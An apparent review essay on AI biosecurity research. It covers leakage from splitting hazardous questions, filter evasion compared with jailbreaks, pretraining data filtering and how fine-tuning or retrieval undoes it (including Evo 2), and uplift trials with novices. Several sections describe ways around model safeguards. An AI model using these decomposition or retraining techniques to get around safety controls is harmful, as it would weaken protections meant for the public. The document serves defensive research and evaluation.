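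Someone planning to defraud elderly people can ask how banks warn customers about suspicious payments, but a new bank employee could reasonably ask the same thing. No single answer explains how to commit fraud, but several together may help someone do it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) describes this problem mathematically.

They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, as with a jailbreak, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary only wants to learn something, and can learn a little from each permitted answer. Most safety tests check for forbidden outputs, so they miss this gradual gain.

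To measure the gain, Glukhov and colleagues use multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. They record the probability that the attacker's own model gives to the correct option before and after it questions the guarded model:

Leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

Suppose the probability rises from 25% to 90%. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15. If the attacker learns nothing from the answers, the two probabilities are equal and the leakage is zero.

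The logarithm measures the relative change, and multiplying by the final probability keeps trivial changes from looking important. For example, rises from 0.1% to 0.9% and from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the leakage is 0.02 for the first and 1.98 for the second. This difference is reasonable because an attacker who still gives the right answer less than a 1% chance has learned almost nothing useful.

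In their experiment, a small model sent questions to a larger one that had filters on its inputs and outputs. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage in biology was 0.95 when the questions were split, compared with 0.43 for a well-known jailbreak method. Splitting also set off the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. In chemistry, leakage was 0.48 with splitting and 0.32 with the jailbreak, a difference that could be due to chance. With a small Llama model as the attacker, splitting clearly did better in both subjects.

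One defence is to limit expected leakage. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that returns a blank answer more often when the real answer could reveal more. They prove that any defence that guarantees such a limit also makes the model less useful to ordinary users. The new bank employee, for example, would get the same blank answers as the fraudster. The developer would also have to estimate how much each answer helps an attacker with every forbidden question, without knowing what the attacker already knows.

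Later work found a similar leak of private data. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret from its context, its unrelated answers still give away some information about the secret. A specially trained attacker recovered full US Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Whether safety can belong to a model

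Narayanan and Kapoor made the general argument in March 2024, before these experiments. Their main example in AI Snake Oil is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful page. The email may only mention a project deadline and ask the reader to follow a link. The harm is in the linked page, which isn't part of the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

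Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation, because true statements in a misleading context can do more damage than false ones. An attacker can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links, belong where the attack arrives. For the flawed code in the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the equivalent defence is careful review by the open-source project that receives it.

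Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. A model needs no context to refuse a request for such content, because no such request is legitimate. They originally gave sexual images made without the subject's consent as another example, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot know whether the subject consented. They still think a ban on all nudity is often worthwhile, since users lose far less from it than from a ban on emails.

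The image experiment shows the limits of such a ban. DALL-E 3 almost never broke its rule against nudity when asked directly, yet the pair of models produced nude pictures, because DALL-E 3 only had to supply an ordinary picture of a clothed adult. Whether the final image is wrong depends on consent, as the essay's correction says, but the ban fails either way. Even where content is harmful in itself, the exception guarantees only that a model has enough information to refuse a direct request for it, and a model asked for an innocent picture receives no forbidden request. The protection is complete only if every model that could make the final change also refuses, and nobody can ensure that for open models that people run at home.

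The exception has a practical use outside the model, because a website can recognise and remove a picture that is harmful in itself without knowing who made it or why. A phishing email looks like any other email, so it can't be identified from its content alone.

Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agrees with many of the essay's points but rejects blanket statements that exclude either the model or the system as a place for safeguards. He thinks developers have to work out case by case where a safeguard does the most good. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is not useless.

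### What a refusal still costs an attacker

The results for GPT-5 support building limits into the model. Even with the best splitting method, attackers got about half of the biology questions right, while o3-mini got 78% right when asked directly. GPT-5 is the more capable model but answered only 48% of the smaller questions it received, so its refusals probably still kept a good deal from the attackers. Refusals also force attackers to split their questions, which takes more effort and gives worse results than directly asking a model that will answer.

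Copying the experiment of Russinovich and colleagues also takes skill. It requires an open model without refusals, a computer that can run it, and a harness that keeps track of a long task. Most people who type a harmful question into a chat window have none of these. The weaker open models often failed even when the researchers had provided everything else.

This barrier may not last, because once one skilled person has published a working harness, others only need to install it. People can also split a task by hand. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb. The case shows that splitting a task needs no expertise, but not that ChatGPT made the attack easier, since a search engine could have answered the fireworks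 question.

A company can make splitting harder by looking at all of an account's requests together. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to be much easier than judging single requests, because an account with hundreds of requests gives an analyst more evidence. Brown and colleagues tested automatic detectors, scoring each by how often it ranked a harmful example above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On single requests, an ordinary detector scored 0.60 for split questions and 0.71 for jailbreaks, and special training raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. A larger model that examined the most suspicious requests from a whole account scored 0.86, but false alarms rose sharply when harmful requests made up only a small share of an account's use.

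Account checks also cover only a company's own accounts. Russinovich and colleagues point out that an attacker can divide the work among several accounts or providers, though this takes more identities and more coordination. No provider sees the attacker assemble the final result on their own computer. Russinovich and colleagues also suggest making it harder to strip refusals from open models, which would make the weak model in the pair more difficult to obtain.

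*Position* (2026), which argues for treating hard limits on capability as a separate goal from alignment, recommends combining controls on training data, on the model itself and on the system around it. It lists the way models combine harmless pieces of knowledge as an open problem. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) would instead give sensitive answers only to users whose identity the company has verified. The company would then have some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. But the check would not stop questions harmless enough for anyone to ask, and Jones and colleagues needed Claude to answer only questions of that kind.

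## Hazardous biology left out of training data

Data filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. People can still supply it later by training the model further on the missing documents or pasting them into its prompt.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested both of these ways around a filter. The researchers, from the open AI research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, trained several language models from scratch on the same data, with and without filtering.

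### How the filter chose documents

The filter was based on 24,453 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. The papers belong to WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon. A language model read most of the papers and picked out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing, to produce a blocklist of about 6,000 terms.

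Ordinary software then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. In the full version of the filter, the rest went to a classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples to separate threat-related biology from everything else. A newspaper article about a flu season could pass this check even if it contained several blocked terms. Because most documents never went to the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

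The researchers mainly tested two simpler versions. The strong filter had no classifier and discarded every document with two or more blocked terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training data. The weak filter did the same, except in a short final phase of training on more specialised text, where it used the classifier to avoid discarding harmless documents.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models were weak even for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their computing budget on filtering experiments.

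### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a stricter version with 1,076 questions, in which they show the model each answer separately and count the one it assigns the highest probability as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

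| Model | Hazard questions, choices shown (%) | Hazard questions, stricter version (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

On the stricter version, where they couldn't see the answer choices, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When they could see the choices, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, which would explain why it disappears in the stricter version.

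The general scores barely fell, even though the strong filter removed about a twelfth of the data. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a test of guessing the last word of a passage, which has no obvious connection to biology.

These scores probably understate how much leaving out this data hurts some users, such as vaccine researchers. The separate test of harmless biology used high-school and college questions, and it excluded virology because that subject overlapped too much with the hazard test.

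### Further training on the missing papers

O'Brien and colleagues next trained the filtered models on the papers that the filter was designed to exclude, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models' hazard scores rose but, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

Circuit breaking, which is applied after ordinary training and scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, was much less durable than filtering. A little further training undid it, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models learned nothing hazardous from the same text.

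However, a training run like the one used to attack the filtered models costs only about $50, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could almost certainly run more.

EleutherAI expects an attacker to have more trouble getting the data to retrain a filtered model than getting the computing time. WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need a similar collection on actually dangerous topics. EleutherAI therefore claims only that filtering resists tampering by people who have little data. Even those people may be able to train on a safeguarded model's harmless answers, which Kaunismaa and colleagues used to train an open model.

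### Giving the model the missing page

A language model trained without Norwegian ferry timetables cannot tell a passenger when the last boat leaves. If someone pastes the timetable into the prompt, the model can answer at once, because it learned to read timetables from many other documents. A developer can filter out knowledge such as departure times, but could not filter out a general skill such as reading without ruining the model.

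O'Brien and colleagues tested how much this matters for hazardous biology by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers. An expert would know the answers, while a non-expert would struggle without the abstract but find the questions trivial with it. The models answered the questions from memory ("closed-book") and with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

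The filtered models scored close to chance when answering from memory, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract. EleutherAI suggests that a small gap may remain because the best answers draw on both memory and the text.

A search tool that finds the right page can therefore undo most of what the filter achieved on questions like these. Real searching is harder than the open-book test because the researchers always supplied the correct abstract. A model with a search tool has to choose good search terms, recognise a useful page among misleading ones, and often combine several pages. People who know little about a subject tend to be bad at all of this, and a filtered model might be too. Answering the questions also required reading only one abstract, which is much easier than planning an experiment or working out why it failed.

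Circuit breaking partly made up for the filter's weakness. Models with both protections did badly on the questions even when the answer was in the prompt. But none of the defences worked against an attacker who trained the model further and then gave it the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a model can find something by searching, a person usually can too, so the model may add little to what that person could do alone. Trials with human participants could measure how much it helps to have a model do the searching and reading.

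### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of organisms (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). It predicts the next letter in a sequence, which also lets it estimate how harmful a mutation is or generate new DNA.

The open model's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They said they wanted to be sure that the model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

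At first, the exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2 rivalled leading models at predicting the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins, but its predictions for the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When researchers prompted it to generate the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

The usual measure of how well such a model predicts a sequence is perplexity, roughly the number of options it is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 had a median perplexity of 3.83 on 12 viruses that infect humans, hardly better than guessing.

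Black and colleagues then trained Evo 2 further on the genomes of 110 other human viruses, and its perplexity on the 12 test viruses fell to 3.55. Training it on bacterial viruses instead gave 3.73, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

They also tested whether the model could predict which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus escape the immune system. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the retrained model scored 0.59 and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. The retrained model had recovered some ability, but it gave no extra help on this task to anyone who could use the specialised tool.

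Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that training a model on a virus's close relatives quickly restores its ability to predict that virus. They further trained Evo 2 on all but one species of a virus genus, then tested it on the omitted species. After less than an hour of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor, Evo 2 predicted that species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training.

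The results were much weaker when Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus. In one virus family, perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In the other, it did not fall significantly. Leaving out a larger branch therefore gives more protection than leaving out a single species, which is of little use if its relatives are available.

Further training also improved Evo 2's predictions of how mutations affect human viruses. After about 29 hours on an H100, the correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But ESM-2 is relatively poor at viral proteins, and Wei and colleagues describe the correlation as modest.

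The researchers got almost the same result, 0.159, without retraining Evo 2. They recorded the model's internal activity and used a few thousand mutations with known effects to fit a simple formula that predicts a mutation's effect from that activity. They conclude that Evo 2 had already learned something relevant from the DNA it was trained on. But the same procedure scored about 0.10 with Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model not trained on DNA sequences, so much of the result could come from the known examples used to fit the formula.

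Both studies tested prediction, but not whether a retrained Evo 2 could design a working virus, the ability that most concerned its developers.

### Filtering in larger models

Black, Wei and their colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2, so they could not tell how much ability the filter had removed or whether retraining restored all of it. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem in October 2026 by training matching protein models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins.

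Filtering had a greater effect on the larger models, apparently because they make better use of viral data. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with viral proteins filtered out. On other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally with size.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. These figures exclude collecting the data, but most of the relevant protein data is already public.

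Some of the ability returned even without viral data. Maiwald and colleagues gave the largest filtered model further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The same training improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

Language models follow the same trend with size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports it in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports it in models of up to 5 billion. Leading models are far larger, and little public evidence exists about filtering in them. Several of their developers had mentioned filtering by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues noted that none had explained exactly what they removed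 or how well it worked.

A developer that filters hazardous biology out of a model's training data may still want a version for virologists. Rathi and Radford expect that the developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently, but that an attacker would find this expensive. Roland and colleagues instead keep each sensitive subject in its own module, a small group of parameters that the developer can switch off. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the rest of the model. With the module off, the model behaves much like one trained without that text.

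The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in a model with 800 million parameters. One training run produced five versions of the model, for a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models separately. Switched-off subjects were harder to restore than subjects removed after training, but the researchers allowed only about half a million tokens of retraining, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The modules would protect a model only if its developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who downloads all the modules can switch them on.

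### Rare facts and general skills

Roland and colleagues also tested the limits of filtering on children's stories. They left all stories about deadlines out of the training data, then measured how well the model predicted such stories. It did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training. Stories about deadlines have mostly the same kinds of sentences, characters and mishaps as other stories, so the model could learn most of what it needed from those.

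A specific laboratory finding may appear in only a few papers, and a model that has not read them usually can't work it out from general biology. O'Brien and colleagues argue that other researchers had less success filtering out toxic text because insulting someone requires no rare facts, so a model can learn to do it from almost any part of the internet.

Even for rare facts, filtering works best when the knowledge is scattered through a huge training set, in documents that an attacker could not easily find or would not recognise as useful. If a fact is on the first page of search results, a model can recover it with a search tool. Filtering is less useful for virus genomes, because researchers keep many of them in public databases, sorted by species.

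Retraining a model also requires skill, but other models can increasingly supply it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that general-purpose language models can help people undo the safeguards on open biological models. A coding agent needs no knowledge of viruses to do this, because setting up a training run is ordinary programming. GovAI expects filtering to slow or deter attackers rather than stop them.

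For models that stay on a company's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest pairing the filter with limits on search. The company would keep sensitive biology in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. Restricting access to the database would achieve less with an unfiltered model, which would already have learned much of the same material in training.

No published experiment appears to have tested filtered training data together with restricted search. A good one would compare filtered and unfiltered models with no search, restricted search and open search, on tasks that require finding and combining several documents. It would also have to account for users who find a paper themselves and paste it into the chat, which restricting the search tool would not prevent. The company could still refuse to answer if it checks what users submit.

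Users of an open-weight model choose their own search tool, so the people who hold the data may be the only ones left who can refuse access. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well and could not simply generalise from other families. Restricting access to data on a newly discovered family might therefore keep this ability out of open models for a while, but it would not affect genomes that people have already downloaded.

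## Trials of whether AI help lets people do dual-use biology

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model adds to what people can do with the internet alone. These trials cover dual-use biology, meaning methods used in medicine that could also help someone build a weapon. In the main trials of 2025 and 2026, models helped novices a great deal with computer work, but much less, if at all, in the laboratory.

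### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they choose a safer task that needs similar skills, such as producing a harmless one. They divide the volunteers into two groups at random, which makes it unlikely that most of the talented people end up in one group. Both groups can use ordinary websites and videos, but only one can use AI models. The difference between their success rates is the marginal uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from January 2024, describes a trial that made this kind of comparison with GPT-4.

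Researchers should also decide what counts as success before they see the results. A trial with many measures will probably have at least one that favours the model by luck, and a team that chose its measure afterwards could report only that one. The people who grade participants' work don't need to know who had a model, although the participants themselves always will.

To show whether a model helps, a trial needs a task that is neither too easy nor too hard. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). Anthropic found no uplift, but even the people without a model did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help.

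*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the model's effect.

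Trials published in early 2024, including OpenAI's, compared written attack plans and found no statistically significant advantage for people who had access to AI models. The models tested are now far out of date.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The research group Active Site then ran the largest trial so far of whether such models could help a beginner do hands-on biology work, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

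The trial enrolled 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. The first group, of 77 people, could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added in August. The models' safety classifiers were off. The other 76 people had only the internet.

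The five tasks imitated the steps a laboratory takes to make a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so that the graders could not tell which group a sample came from.

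Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, which was completing all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by about 2.6.

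Nine successes were too few to support further conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They lowered the standard for virus production after the trial but before they learned who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the change to favor either group.

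The partial results favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so these results overlap and are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be.

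The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the tasks separately. So even the nine people who completed the central tasks did not show that they could carry out a whole project by themselves.

### Wrong advice about DNA

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. It found a cause of beginners' failures other than lack of practical skill, the explanation many readers thought the trial had proved. The analysis, by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, concentrates on the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them, and they could make both choices entirely at a computer.

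Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those as having chosen correctly. But many had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Judging by the notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their final attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. Twelve produced the correct DNA. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of the 12 out of 56, or 21%, that the original count implies.

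If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose well may also have been more careful in the hands-on work.

The models tested often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

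### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI help had a much larger effect when novices did not have to handle equipment. The study, by the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and others, used eight sets of tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding or design task each, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4.

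Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The effect varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Novices, internet only (%) | Novices with models (%) | Experts without AI (%) |
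|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7 | 77.8 | not given |
| Long virology problem | 58.2 | 53.4 | not given |

The models gave no measurable advantage on the long virology problem, perhaps because both groups had received the paper that described the method and didn't have to find that knowledge themselves. The result is only weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

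The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time. Most of the written answers came from only ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better than average at using them.

Models working alone often beat novices who had access to models. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%, so the novices must often have failed to get the right answer from the models or rejected it. The models' safeguards don't seem to explain this, since 89.6% of assisted participants reported no difficulty with them. But some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and some of the questions were ordinary science that no safeguard should block.

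### Planning an attack on paper

Anthropic's planning trials dealt more directly with biological weapons, but participants only wrote plans and did not carry them out. They had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would need. Anthropic reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, received much higher scores and made substantially fewer critical errors.

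Each group had only eight to ten people, according to *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. One or two unusually able people could shift the average of a group that small. Anthropic still treated the improving test results as a reason for caution and put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out serious uplift. The comparison lists no such trial for six other developers.

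In 2026 Anthropic ran similar trials with trained biologists and a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, part of an unofficial summary of the model's system card, reports that participants working on a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of about one error may reflect who took part more than which model they used. Nobody produced a complete protocol. *CB Threat Models*, another part of the summary, describes a separate trial about a catastrophic scenario, in which graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out.

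### Why written gains may not reach the laboratory

A beginner may fail in the laboratory because they lack knowledge, lack manual skill, or can't get the information that the model could provide. These problems need different remedies, and a written test measures only some of them.

Models should help most with missing knowledge, such as which materials to order. In the Active Site trial, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models helped novices less than the models' test scores implied partly because novices may not recognise wrong suggestions that an expert could spot and ignore.

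Manual skill is harder to pass on in text. Lack of it is evidently a real obstacle, but a smaller one than many had assumed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show how to handle a flask without contaminating it. So few people passed the initial test of measuring liquids that the researchers introduced an easier standard on the second day. But more than half of the people without models grew cells, a task that experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Anthropic's small 2024 trial pointed the same way.

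The third problem, which researchers call elicitation, is getting a model to do what it is capable of. Of the Active Site participants with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Newer models have a similar weakness when they work by themselves. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's own decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a beginner wouldn't know which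 one to give. The scoring is somewhat strict, since the laboratory's decision may not have been the only good one.

Laboratory evidence is also messier than exam questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test built on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that professional scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with experiments.

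### Agents that run biological software

Specialised programs can predict how a protein will fold or propose new proteins, but someone has to choose the right program, install it, prepare the data, write scripts and interpret the output. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes two possible effects of language-model agents. They could let beginners use software that previously needed an expert, or let experts design things that neither they nor the software could design before. The evidence so far is much better for the first effect.

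*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with biologists who could program and had doctorates or similar experience. One task was to write a script that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA. The experts had up to five hours and averaged 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores in all ten runs. When asked to design DNA fragments, Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the requests and had a perfect score on the rest. Some of the experts' mistakes were in programming, so the agents' higher scores do not necessarily mean that they understood more biology.

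Liu and colleagues also tested scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot. A person gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, photographs of the robot and the positions of the materials, then passed back any error messages. All three runs assembled the DNA correctly. The model turned written instructions into working code, which is useful but not new science. The code also let the robot do some of the careful handling that beginners find hard. Agents did worse on a task for which no published method existed.

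Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents for RAND. Many scored around 80% when asked which program performs a given function. When the question described a realistic design problem, scores mostly fell to between 30% and 70%, and the leading closed models often refused. In a further test, most agents could run two programs themselves, but not every time. Many failures came from mishandling data, such as submitting a protein of the wrong length.

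One of the programs, ESM3, designs proteins. Lee and colleagues asked the agents to use it to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein while keeping the parts that make it work. When the prompt listed those parts, the agents preserved nearly all of them. Without the list, they often preserved only some, and ESM3 may have restored others on its own. Much of the biological knowledge therefore came from the user or the software, while the agents mainly operated the program. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown whether any would work.

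*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, an earlier test of six models with protein design software, had similar results. Three models refused everything. The other three could find information and sometimes run the programs, but were inconsistent at planning and at using biological facts to guide the design. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased model that beat every expert score on knowledge tests. The model's results on agent tasks were strong but less conclusive.

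Agents also seem to be starting to add scientific ability. *Section 2* reports that Claude Mythos Preview nearly matched leading human experts on a task that involved modelling and designing genetic sequences. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, estimates that the human participants had two to ten times more resources than the model, so the test may understate what such models can do. Good performance on one computer task does not, however, show that a model can produce a design that works in a living cell.

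### How much a way around a restriction changes

A workaround does not by itself show that a restriction is worthless, because getting around the restriction may not help people do more. In the Active Site trial, participants had the leading models without safety classifiers for eight weeks, and the trial found no increase in how many completed the central tasks. A jailbreak or a search tool that restored the same abilities would probably not have helped them more. The result also limits how much benefit can be attributed to the restriction, since a safeguard can't prevent uplift that the unrestricted model does not provide.

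On computer tasks the uplift was large, and most people got it without apparent trouble from safeguards. A workaround for the restriction matters more on these tasks, though it may restore only part of the uplift. Suppose that 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 30% with an unrestricted model, and 15% with a restricted model and a workaround. The workaround recovers 5 of the 20 percentage points, so the restriction still prevents three quarters of the uplift. Measuring this would require a trial with all three groups, and none of the novice trials had all three.

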